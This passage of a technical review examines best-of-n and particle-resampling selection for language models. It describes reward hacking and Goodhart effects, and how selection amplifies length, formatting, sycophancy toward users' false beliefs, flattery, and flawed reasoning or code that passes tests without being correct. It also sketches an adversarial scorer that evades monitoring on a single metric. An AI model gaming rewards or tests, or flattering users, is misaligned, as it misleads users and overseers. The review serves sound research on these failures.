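To test this, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average gold gain for any n up to 8,192. In theory, the peak should grow linearly with √(log M), which rises by only 40 per cent over that 500-fold increase in data. They fitted the slope and intercept to the data. For their smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in the peaks, but a line in log M explained 99.0 per cent, so those data hardly distinguish the two. The evidence for the square root is better for the two larger proxies trained on error-free labels.

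The bound fits the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curves and gives a reason for them to level off, but it doesn't imply that they fall. They fall only if the proxy ranks some of the best-scoring answers wrongly, and a limit on the information in its training data doesn't determine how it will rank answers that the data barely covers.

### What a gold reward model can't show

A gold reward model makes it practical to score thousands of answers per prompt, but its scores are not human judgements, as an example from Gao and colleagues shows. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, best-of-n returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it returned an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it returned one about potholes that damage passing vehicles. This scored 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the averaged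 curve counts the change from sponge to potholes as an improvement.

Gao and colleagues note that their experiment measures the mismatch between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but not between those labels and what people want. Annotators may choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. The gold and proxy models may also make the same mistakes, particularly when they come from the same family and the proxy has learned from the gold model's labels. Selecting for a shared mistake raises both scores, so true quality could peak earlier than the gold score or decline more steeply.

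### Tests on answers that can be checked

This problem doesn't arise in mathematics and programming tasks, because answers can be checked against a known result or a set of tests. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from three benchmarks, and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project chose among up to 512 answers to each question.

| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
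|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On GSM8K, two newer reward models of similar size did worse than this one and also showed a rise and fall. The decline is therefore not an artefact of using a gold reward model.

The decline is also not universal. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 256 answers to each GSM8K and MATH-500 problem and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, as they normally are, none of the curves had a statistically supported decline. One reward model showed a decline on MATH-500 when it was given only the answers. The accuracy of the answers it selected peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256.

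They then examined a public collection called Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has 32 answers per question, a record of which answers are correct, and scores from many reward models. They tested 13 learned reward models on five benchmarks, for 65 combinations. The top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than average in only six combinations, all on the programming benchmark. On that benchmark, Eurus-RM-7B had the classic curve, with a peak at n = 2 and a loss of 6 points by n = 32. Three other reward models lowered accuracy from n = 2 onwards, by between 8 and 17 points at n = 32. One of these was Nemotron-340B, by far the largest of the four, so size alone didn't prevent the problem. For all four, a smaller n chosen on half the questions also gave better results on the other half, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

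A reward model can be of little use even when its curve shows no decline. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) compares best-of-32 in the same collection with a rule that ignores the scores and always returns the answer in a fixed position, such as the seventh. On 30 of 70 combinations of benchmark and scorer, the reward model did worse than the best such rule. The comparison is demanding because the best position is picked in hindsight. With about 500 questions per benchmark, the luckiest of 32 positions could beat the average one by four or five points by chance. Still, a reward model that fails this test has added very little to the base model's accuracy, or has lowered it.

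The effect of increasing n also depends on the reward model. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports that weaker evaluators became more likely to choose the wrong answer as n rose from 16 to 64, while stronger ones continued to benefit. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* measures whether a robot completes its task when a faulty verifier picks its actions. On one handover task, completion fell from 50 per cent at n = 5 to 10 per cent at n = 75. On a set of obstacle-avoidance tasks, performance dropped between n = 30 and n = 50 and partly recovered at n = 75, similar to the late rises that Khalaf and colleagues saw. The paper selected these tasks because they showed the effect strongly, so they don't indicate how common it is.

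Most of the tests that found no decline stopped at 32 or 256 candidates, whereas Gao and colleagues went to 60,000. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top scores can change average accuracy by at most the probability that at least one of the n candidates has such a score. If a reward model is wrong only about the top 0.1 per cent, the effect can't exceed about 3 percentage points at n = 32, but it could reach 23 points at n = 256. They also simulated bounded rewards with independent heavy-tailed errors, where the gain from selection must eventually vanish. By n = 512, quality had clearly declined with the heaviest tails but was still rising with the lightest of these.

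## Which unintended traits has best-of-n been found to amplify?

When accuracy falls as n grows, the curve doesn't show what the winning answers have in common. Researchers can find out by measuring particular traits of the winners. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a formula that covers any such trait z, provided its values are bounded:

shift in the mean = n × Cov(z, uⁿ⁻¹)

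Here u is the answer's score percentile and n × uⁿ⁻¹ is its relative fitness, so this is the selection term of the Price equation.

Testing a prediction of this kind requires the observed shift, the trait's correlation with the score, and usually the trait's spread among answers to the same prompt. Few experiments provide all three.

### Length

*PIKA*, a 2025 paper on synthetic training data, includes a test that amounts to best-of-5. A reward model scored five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were on average 7.5 per cent longer than the rejected ones, at 5,343 characters against 4,969. The longest candidate was chosen on 30.8 per cent of prompts, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. *PIKA* reasonably concludes that length is not the dominant factor in the scores, but length clearly has some influence.

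The correlation between length and score was 0.31. If the two were jointly normal, the highest-scoring of five answers would also be the longest about 32 per cent of the time, close to the observed figure. The match may be partly luck, because 0.31 is the correlation over all prompts together, while selection compares answers to the same prompt. Predicting how much selection changes the average length in characters would also require the spread of lengths.

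Correlations of this size seem to persist despite attempts to remove them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 between length and score for reward models whose training was meant to eliminate length bias. Under the normal model, best-of-16 would lengthen answers by about 0.65 and 0.47 standard deviations, respectively.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested whether the extra length improves quality. They edited a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model to give less weight to superficial traits. The original and edited versions then chose from the same pools of answers by two base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, at n = 16, 64 and 256. The edited version chose less verbose answers, and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated their quality about the same as that of the original's choices. Some of the verbosity that the original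 version selected therefore brought no gain in quality.

A scorer with less length bias doesn't necessarily select short answers. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), best-of-n with ODIN, a reward model designed to separate length from other qualities, shifted the selected answers mainly towards medium lengths. Annotators also sometimes favour the longer answer, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the error rate on such prompts.

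In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used length itself as the score, sampling eight answers from 7-billion-parameter Llama models and keeping the longest. This raised the average length from 100 to 141 tokens on general questions, from 203 to 249 on technical questions and from 59 to 117 in conversations. Simulated annotators, used to judge quality, preferred the longer answers to ordinary ones 48 per cent of the time on general questions, 57 per cent on technical questions and 52 per cent in conversations. Only the result for technical questions differed significantly from 50 per cent.

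The same figures can be used to predict how much best-of-8 would increase length with the learned reward models for these tasks, whose scores had correlations of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 with length. If length and score are jointly normal, choosing the highest-scoring of eight outputs should increase length by the correlation times the increase from choosing the longest.

| Test | n | Correlation of length and score | Predicted | Observed |
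|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PIKA*, how often the longest answer wins | 5 | 0.31 | 32% | 30.8% |
| Singhal and colleagues, general questions | 8 | 0.72 | +30 tokens | No figure |
| Same, technical questions | 8 | 0.55 | +25 tokens | No figure |
| Same, conversations | 8 | 0.67 | +39 tokens | No figure |

The last three predictions remain untested, because the lengths that Singhal and colleagues report for reward-based optimization come from reinforcement learning rather than best-of-n. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch found that best-of-n changed length little, but they used different reward models.

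### Lists and bold text

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) measured how best-of-n sampling affects formatting. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated n answers to each prompt, and four reward models were each used to select the best one. With all four, the share of selected answers containing bold text or lists rose with n. With a reward model trained on data deliberately biased towards both, the share with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent. Without the correlation between formatting and score, we can't calculate a predicted increase to compare with these figures.

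The increase in lists may partly reflect what readers want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' choices with people's, using answers that a language model had rewritten to change mainly one trait. Of the five traits studied, the reward models came closest to human judgements on structure, disagreeing with the human majority in only about 15 per cent of cases. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time.

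### Errors that several reward models share

Averaging several reward models should help if they make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with sets of five that differed only in their random seeds. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from 16 answers more than half the time, and one model's winners scored much lower under the other. On a summarization task, a larger reward model preferred winners chosen by the average of five such models to unselected summaries 90 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for winners chosen by a single model.

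Averaging reward models' scores can't remove an error that all the models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimizing against an ensemble with a common bias leads to the behaviour that the biased average rewards. Under best-of-n, averaging can even strengthen selection for the trait behind the bias. Suppose each score is the sum of quality, a shared bonus for some trait, and noise specific to that reward model, all independent and normal with variances of 1, 0.25 and 1. The trait then has a correlation of 0.33 with any single score. Averaging five scores reduces the noise variance to 0.2, which raises the correlation to 0.42. At n = 16, selecting by the average raises the trait by 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 for a single score. The gain in quality also grows by a quarter, so the ensemble is still better, even though it selects more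 strongly for the unwanted trait.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. On questions with a known answer, agreeing with a false belief also fails the true objective, so performance on that objective necessarily falls as sycophancy rises.

Shapira and colleagues first measured on which prompts reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

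They then ran best-of-n with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers had measured the score gaps on answers from a different model, so this was a genuine prediction, though only of the direction of change. In theory, a gap in average scores guarantees that direction only under weak selection, and a few very high-scoring answers could reverse it at larger n.

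If a share p of the base model's answers agree with a user's false belief, selection shifts that share by p × (1 − p) times the difference in average fitness between agreeing and correcting answers. Selection therefore changes little when the base model almost always corrects the belief.

Since selection pushes sycophancy up on some prompts and down on others, the overall average can fall. It fell in an older study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The answers came from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and the scores came from the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. As n rose from 1 to 32, the answers changed less to fit a belief the user had stated, and they less often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

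The same preference model consistently selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers began each conversation with a short dialogue in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-n could therefore have reduced sycophancy further than it did. A scorer can reward truth on balance and still give too much credit to agreeing with the user, so measuring only whether a trait rises above its base rate would miss this kind of bias.

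Sharma and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which they instructed the base model to be sycophantic about 266 common misconceptions and drew 4,096 answers for each. Selecting answers with the Claude 2 preference model still reduced sycophancy overall. But on the hardest group of misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the selected answers agreed with the user, compared with about 25 per cent for an ideal scorer that always ranks truthful answers first. The ideal scorer fails only when no candidate is truthful, so on about half of the hardest misconceptions the preference model ranked a sycophantic answer above a truthful one.

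### Flattering, vague and confident answers

Flattering the user is a different trait from agreeing with a false claim, and the evidence on it comes from comparisons between pairs of answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The four reward models they tested were close to the human rate on flattery, but disagreed with the human majority on vagueness and jargon in more than half of cases. Across all five traits studied, the average correlation between a trait and a reward model's choices was 0.36, compared with −0.12 for human choices.

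These figures allow a rough forecast for best-of-2. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a judge chooses the flattering answer in 80 per cent of mixed pairs. A quarter of draws contain two flattering answers and half are mixed, so the share of flattering winners is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 65 per cent. The forecast assumes that the judge would choose between natural answers as it does between edited ones. In natural answers, flattery may accompany other traits that affect the score, which the edits were designed to exclude. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't run best-of-n, so their results can't be used to check the forecast.

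Even less is known about confident tone. Liu, Miao and colleagues list confidence as a trait that can raise a reward model's scores without making an answer more correct. But their best-of-n results concern quality, verbosity and sycophancy, and don't show how quickly confident wording becomes more common as n grows.

### Reasoning that looks right but isn't

A false positive is a solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy was lower when measured by a manual check of the working than by the final answer. The gap persisted at different values of n, both for selection among complete solutions and for step-by-step search. General-purpose models produced more false positives than specialized mathematics models on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition.

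Best-of-n can amplify flawed solutions that reach the right answer if the scorer checks only the final answer. Such a scorer gives these solutions the same score as sound ones, so selection can't change the ratio between them. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's solutions to a problem are sound, 10 per cent reach the right answer through an error, and 60 per cent are wrong. With many candidates, almost every selected solution has the right answer. Flawed solutions with correct answers therefore rise from 10 to about 25 per cent of what the user receives, while sound solutions rise from 30 to about 75 per cent.

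A scorer can do more harm than this while appearing to work well. Suppose developers check the winners with an older score, W, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of the reasoning. The new scorer uses W minus 0.2 times quality, with both measured in standard deviations, so it mostly follows W but favours the worse answer when W scores are close. If everything is jointly normal, the new score has a correlation of 0.98 with W and 0.33 with quality. At every n, the winners' gain in W is only 2 per cent smaller than it would be if they were selected by W, but their gain in quality is about 35 per cent smaller. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the gain in W is 13 per cent smaller than under selection by W, and the gain in quality disappears. This would be an adversarial form of Goodhart's law, and it would be hard to detect by monitoring W alone.

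### Code that passes the tests without solving the task

Programs offer a clearer measurement because researchers can write extra tests that the selection procedure doesn't use. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan did this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) for two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Models from the Llama, Code Llama, Command and GPT-4o families wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger hidden set to check whether passing programs were correct.

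Weaker models' passing programs failed the hidden tests more often. This limits what extra attempts can achieve, because sampling again doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Even with unlimited attempts, several of the weaker models would be less accurate than GPT-4o with one attempt. The models are now old and the tasks are easy, but the limit applies to any verifier that sometimes passes a wrong answer.

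Stroebl and colleagues return no program if none passes, so more attempts also change which tasks get an answer. Suppose two kinds of task are equally common. On easy tasks, half of all programs are correct and no wrong program passes. On hard tasks, 2 per cent of programs are correct and another 2 per cent are wrong but pass. With one attempt per task, about 4 per cent of the returned programs are wrong. With 100 attempts, nearly every task gets a program, and about 25 per cent of those programs are wrong. The share of returned programs that are wrong stays the same within each kind of task, but the extra attempts mainly add answers to hard tasks. This shift could not occur in the earlier best-of-n calculations, where every prompt returned exactly one answer.

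Whether the extra answers are worth having depends on how much harm a hidden bug does. If a correct program has a value of 1 and a wrong one has a value of −c, another attempt helps on average only when a passing program is correct with a probability above c/(1 + c). That threshold is one half when c is 1 and eight ninths when c is 8. Stroebl and colleagues simulated values of c from 0 to 8 using the HumanEval programs. Even when computation was free, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. For some weak models, it was zero when c was above 1.

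The same study also examined code style, which the tests ignore. False positives, the incorrect programs that passed the original tests, followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less well than correct programs did, for every model and on every measure. The comparison leaves out programs that failed the original tests, so it doesn't show whether selection improved or worsened the average style.

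### The same scorers in reinforcement learning

Several of these studies also used their scorers to train models, often with larger effects than best-of-n. Singhal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the average answer to general questions from 100 to 230 tokens. The longest-of-8 result implies a standard deviation of about 29 tokens within a prompt, so the increase is about 4.5 standard deviations. If lengths were normally distributed, best-of-n would need more than 100,000 candidates to match it, even if it always picked the longest.

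Training also changed other traits substantially. After Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue model against their ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words when Liu, Miao and colleagues trained it with the unedited Mistral reward model, while their judged quality rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10.

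In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, models repeated users' mistakes about poems less often under best-of-n, but more often as reinforcement learning against the same preference model progressed. The starting models and prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. One possible explanation is that training can spread a habit rewarded on some prompts to prompts where the preference model would penalize it, which can't happen under best-of-n.

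## What changes when selection acts on unfinished answers?

Best-of-n scores an answer only after the model has finished writing it, so a single covariance gives the whole shift in a trait. Particle resampling and beam search select repeatedly among partial answers, or prefixes, as the model writes. The model then adds text to the prefixes they keep, so the transmission term of the Price equation is no longer zero.

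### A population of prefixes

Mathematicians describe this kind of repeated selection and growth with Feynman–Kac models, named after the physicist Richard Feynman and the mathematician Mark Kac. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, adapted them to language models. A Feynman–Kac model consists of a rule for extending a prefix, here sampling the next step from the base model, and a weight G that is zero or positive for every prefix. Each round resamples the prefixes in proportion to G and then extends them. With unlimited particles, the probability of a finished answer y after T steps is

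q(y) = p(y) × G₁ × G₂ × … × G_T / Z

where G_t is the weight of the first t steps of y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

The Price equation applies to each round separately. A prefix's relative fitness w is its weight divided by the average weight in that round, and the transmission term accounts for what the base model adds in the next step. Adding up the changes from every round gives the total change from the first steps to the finished answers.

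Suppose half of a model's openings lead to careful solutions and half to brief ones. All the openings are 20 tokens long, but the model writes 300 more tokens after a careful opening and 100 more after a brief one. A PRM scores careful openings 0.9 and brief ones 0.6, and the program resamples the openings once in proportion to their scores. The relative fitnesses are 1.2 and 0.8, and the average final length rises from 220 to 240 tokens. Because all the openings are equally long, fitness has no covariance with current length, and the 20 extra tokens appear entirely in the transmission term. A developer who compared prefix lengths just before and after resampling would see no change.

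The effect moves into the covariance if we replace the trait with a forecast of it. For each prefix, let h be the average value of the trait in the finished answers that the base model would write from there. The next step may raise or lower this forecast, but it doesn't change it on average, because the forecast already averages over all possible next steps. The transmission term then disappears, and

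mean after selection − mean of the base model = sum over rounds of Cov(w, h)

In the example, h is 320 tokens for careful openings and 120 for brief ones, and the covariance is 20. This formula comes from Price's identity rather than the literature on particle methods. It also holds on average for a finite number of particles, if each covariance is taken over the particles present in that round. A trait rises when the prefixes that tend to lead to it receive more weight, even if no prefix shows it yet.

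### The ideal weight for a prefix

Suppose a developer wants finished answers to appear in proportion to p(y) × φ(y). The final weight φ could be 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, or it could be e^(βr), which gives the exponential tilt by the score r. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that the ideal value of a prefix is the average final weight over everything the base model might write next:

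V*(prefix) = sum over continuations of p(continuation | prefix) × φ(whole answer)

If programs could resample so that prefixes appeared in proportion to p × V*, each prefix would be exactly as common as it is at the start of the desired answers. When φ is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, V* is the base model's chance of finishing correctly from a given prefix. Snell and colleagues trained their PRM to estimate this chance.

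With φ = e^(βr), the ideal value is the average of e^(βr), which is larger than e^(β × average score) whenever the score is uncertain. Suppose one opening always leads to a score of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an average score of 1, but at β = 1 their ideal values are 2.7 and 4.2, so the ideal weights favour the opening with the less predictable score. At β = 3 they favour it by a factor of ten.

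V* is usually impossible to calculate, because there are too many continuations. But it satisfies a useful recursion, in which the value of a prefix equals the average value of the prefixes one step longer:

V*(prefix) = average of V*(prefix plus next step)

### When do errors in the intermediate scores cancel?

Let V be any positive score for prefixes, whether or not it is close to V*, and let each weight be the ratio of the new score to the previous one:

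G_t = V(first t steps) / V(first t − 1 steps)

In the product of the weights, every intermediate score appears once above the line and once below, so the product telescopes to

V(complete answer) / V(empty prefix)

With unlimited particles, only the final score then affects the output. If a PRM overrates openings that flatter the user but scores finished answers correctly, flattering openings first become more common and then lose the whole gain, because later score ratios are too low by the same factor. Wang, Wang and Cai (2026), in *LatticeSMC*, prove that this correction works for any choice of prefix scores. Poor intermediate scores make the weights more variable but don't change the method's target distribution. Their experiments generate music and dance, but the proof doesn't depend on the kind of sequence.

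Weights can also correct for a rule that restricts the next token. Lew and colleagues consider a ban on words longer than five letters. If a program only blocks tokens that would immediately break the ban, the model may write "infl" and then be unable to finish "inflation". The particle version also weights each prefix by the total probability of the tokens still allowed, so prefixes that have reached a dead end tend to disappear. With enough particles, the output has the same distribution as the base model's answers that obey the ban.

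With few particles, the errors cancel only partly. Suppose two openings are equally common and both lead to a final score of 0.8, but the PRM scores the first opening 0.4 and the second 0.8. With ratio weights and unlimited particles, the first opening falls to a third of the population, then recovers to half when the final scores arrive. With two particles, one for each opening, resampling has a 44 per cent chance of keeping only the second, and later weights can't bring the first back. If the program draws its answer from the final particles in proportion to their weights, the answer has the first opening only 41 per cent of the time. With 16 particles, eight for each opening, this rises to 49 per cent. A hard cut-off that keeps the higher-scoring half of the openings, as in beam search, drops the first one every time.

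*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of intermediate scores. In its experiment, a small Qwen3 model wrote the first 64 tokens of a story, with 32 particles. All complete sequences had the same final score, so exact sampling would have left the base model's distribution unchanged. The intermediate scores favoured another style, such as a news article's, but this bias shrank to zero by the last token. Across 50 such scoring rules, the output differed more from the base model's when the intermediate scores were less accurate. In a related test, the error fell as the number of particles rose from 2 to 128.

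Not every particle method uses ratios. *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj et al., 2025), an earlier version of *Rollout Roulette*, describes a method that resamples in each round with weights of e^r, where r is the current PRM score. The product of the weights is then e raised to the sum of the scores from every round. Adding the scores makes sense if each one covers only the latest step, because the method starts from the idea that every step has to be acceptable. But the variant that worked best in the paper's tests scores the entire partial answer each time, so a feature of the opening can affect the weights in every round.

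Suppose 10 per cent of openings have a harmless mannerism, and the PRM adds 0.1 to the score of every prefix containing it. Over 40 rounds, the odds of the mannerism grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and with unlimited particles its share of the output rises to 86 per cent. If the weights were instead e raised to the change in score, the 0.1 bonus would count only once, and the share would rise to 11 per cent.

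### How many particles does an imperfect score need?

Selecting among prefixes can find answers that best-of-n would almost never draw. Suppose a solution needs three particular steps, and the model takes each with a probability of one in 16. Best-of-16 draws this solution only 0.4 per cent of the time. Now suppose 16 particles are resampled after each step, using a scorer that gives weight only to prefixes whose steps so far are right. In each round, at least one particle has a 64 per cent chance of taking the right step, and if any do, resampling replaces the rest with copies of them. All three rounds succeed 27 per cent of the time. The solution is then about 1,100 times as common as in the base model, whereas best-of-16 can't make any answer more than 16 times as common. A flaw that takes three equally unlikely steps can become just as common if the PRM mistakenly rewards each of them.

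Real PRMs are less reliable than this scorer. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) study how accurate a PRM has to be. They measure accuracy by the Bellman error, which describes how far the scores depart from the recursion for V*. They compare each prefix's score with the average score of the prefixes one step longer, dividing the larger number by the smaller. If the largest such ratio over all prefixes is 1 + ε, the Bellman error is ε. For example, a prefix with a score of 0.6 whose extensions average 0.5 has a ratio of 1.2, so ε is at least 0.2.

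If the final scores are right, a prefix with k steps still to go has a score within a factor of (1 + ε)^k of its ideal value. With ε = 0.1, this factor can reach 2.6 over 10 steps and almost 14,000 over 100 steps. With ε = 1/T, it stays below e, or about 2.7, however many steps there are.

Zhu and Lu also assume that a score never changes by more than a factor of L in one step. They prove that the following number of particles is enough for a total variation error of at most δ:

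N = L⁶ × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) / (2δ)

An error of 0.1 means that the frequency of every trait is within 10 percentage points of what the final scores alone would produce. For a fixed ε, the required number of particles grows exponentially with T. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the exponential factor stays bounded, and the total running time grows only as L⁶ × T² / δ. In the worst case, any procedure that only samples from the base model and looks up scores provably needs time of at least order (1 + ε)^(2T/3) to reduce the error to a third, so some exponential growth is unavoidable unless the Bellman error is small.

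The formulas don't give practical particle numbers. With L = 2, T = 40 and δ = 0.1, the sufficient number is about 62 trillion at ε = 0.1 and 4 million at ε = 0.025. The lower bound at ε = 0.1, without its constants, is about 13, so the number actually needed could lie almost anywhere in between. The assumption about L also excludes a verifier that gives wrong answers a score of zero, because the ratio between a positive score and zero is infinite.

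Golowich and colleagues need a weaker assumption, that the ideal value can't rise by more than a fixed factor in one step. They also measure the PRM's error by an average over prefixes, whereas Zhu and Lu use the worst case. If the scores are within a constant factor of the ideal values, a number of particles proportional to T² is enough. Under such errors, no particle method that chooses survivors without using later scores can succeed with a fixed number of particles for all T. The minimum grows at least almost as fast as log T, and avoiding this growth would take some form of lookahead. But their theory is still far from practice, because the method worked with 32 particles in several of their own experiments even though the PRM errors were so large that the guarantee was uninformative for that number.

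### Chance and shared ancestry

Resampling changes a small population even when all the weights are equal. If each of N particles independently picks a parent at random, two particles have different parents with probability 1 − 1/N. After t rounds, the chance that they descend from different original prefixes is

(1 − 1/N)^t

Population geneticists call this random loss of variety genetic drift. Using this chance as the measure of diversity, the table gives the percentage of the original diversity that remains.

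| Particles | 10 rounds | 40 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 0.001% | Almost none |
| 16 | 52% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 85% | 53% | 21% |
| 256 | 96% | 86% | 68% |

*Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* proves that, under certain assumptions, the family trees of particles approach the Kingman coalescent, the standard model of ancestry in population genetics, as the number of particles N grows. With equal weights, the latest common ancestor of the whole population is roughly 2N rounds back in this model. For 16 particles that is about 30 rounds, so after 40 rounds all 16 answers will often share the same opening.

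 The simulations in *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) suggest that the result also holds for several other ways of resampling.

Drift doesn't change a trait's average over many runs. If 4 of 16 openings address the reader as "you" and this trait is unrelated to the score, then once all particles share one opening, every answer has the trait in about a quarter of runs and none has it in the rest. But each run loses variety, so a verifier that chooses among the 16 finished answers has much less to choose from than in best-of-16.

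Chance affects which unfinished answers survive even when the scores are perfect. Golowich and colleagues prove that standard particle resampling can need at least on the order of √T particles when every prefix has its ideal value, because each particle's survival depends on which others happen to be present. Their modified algorithm accepts or rejects each new step by comparing its score only with that of its own prefix, and with ideal values it samples exactly using a single particle.

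### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make ancestry collapse faster. The usual measure of how unequal they are is the effective sample size, or ESS:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of particles, N, when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one particle has nearly all the weight. The four candidate first lines for solving 25 × 12 − 40 had PRM scores of 0.70, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.75. With these scores as weights, the ESS is 3.5.

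The ESS is N / (1 + Var(w)), where w is relative fitness. A larger spread of fitness lets selection move a trait further in one round but lowers the ESS, so stronger selection directly reduces diversity. When the draws are independent, the chance that two resampled particles have the same parent is 1/ESS. *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (2020) calls this chance the pair merger rate, and *Genealogical processes of sequential Monte Carlo methods and other non-neutral population models* (2024) also discusses its connection to the ESS. If 16 particles had an ESS of 8 in every round and the weights were unrelated to ancestry, only 0.5 per cent of the original diversity would remain after 40 rounds, compared with 8 per cent under equal weights.

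Resampling loses diversity even when the weights are nearly equal, so many programs resample only when the ESS falls below a threshold. Wang and colleagues use N/2. Until then, the program multiplies each particle's weight by the next one, which postpones selection without discarding any information. Resampling then resets all the weights to the same value. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule in a method for speeding up inference. A small model drafts several continuations, and the weights correct for the difference between its token probabilities and those of a larger model.

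The ESS describes only the current weights. Right after resampling it equals N, even if all N particles are copies of one prefix. A developer who wants to know how much variety is left also has to record each particle's ancestors.

### Hitchhiking

When a successful step in an unfinished answer spreads, everything written before it spreads too. A neutral genetic variant can spread in the same way when it lies near a beneficial mutation on the same chromosome. Recombination gradually separates the variant from the mutation, but prefixes don't recombine, so the earlier text stays attached to the successful step.

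Suppose one of 16 prefixes begins with an apology and also contains a useful idea, which gives it four times the weight of each of the others. After one round, the expected share of prefixes with the apology rises from 6 to 21 per cent. If the prefix's descendants keep the same advantage for two more rounds, the share reaches about 81 per cent, ignoring random variation. With ratio weights, the idea would raise the weight only in the round when it appeared, so the expected share would stay at 21 per cent unless later scores changed.

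Here the trait and the score can become associated by accident among 16 prefixes, whereas a correlated response in best-of-n requires an association across the base model's answers. If apologies and useful ideas are unrelated in the base model, a useful idea is as likely to appear in a prefix without an apology as in one with an apology, so the average rate of apologies over many runs doesn't change. But in any one run, a trait unrelated to the score can spread through all the answers.

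Statisticians call the loss of distinct early histories path degeneracy. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) illustrates a partial remedy called ancestor sampling, which can attach the later part of a saved path to a different beginning. In a 20-step example, it gave accurate results with only five particles. It would be harder to use with text, because a later step often refers to something specific in the original beginning.

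### Particle methods on reasoning problems

Puri and colleagues compared particle resampling with other methods on MATH500, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM and a budget of 64 model generations per problem. The beam search they tested runs separately in several parts of the tree to preserve diversity.

| Base model | One answer | Best-of-64 | Parallel beam search | Particle resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
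| Llama 3.2, 1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

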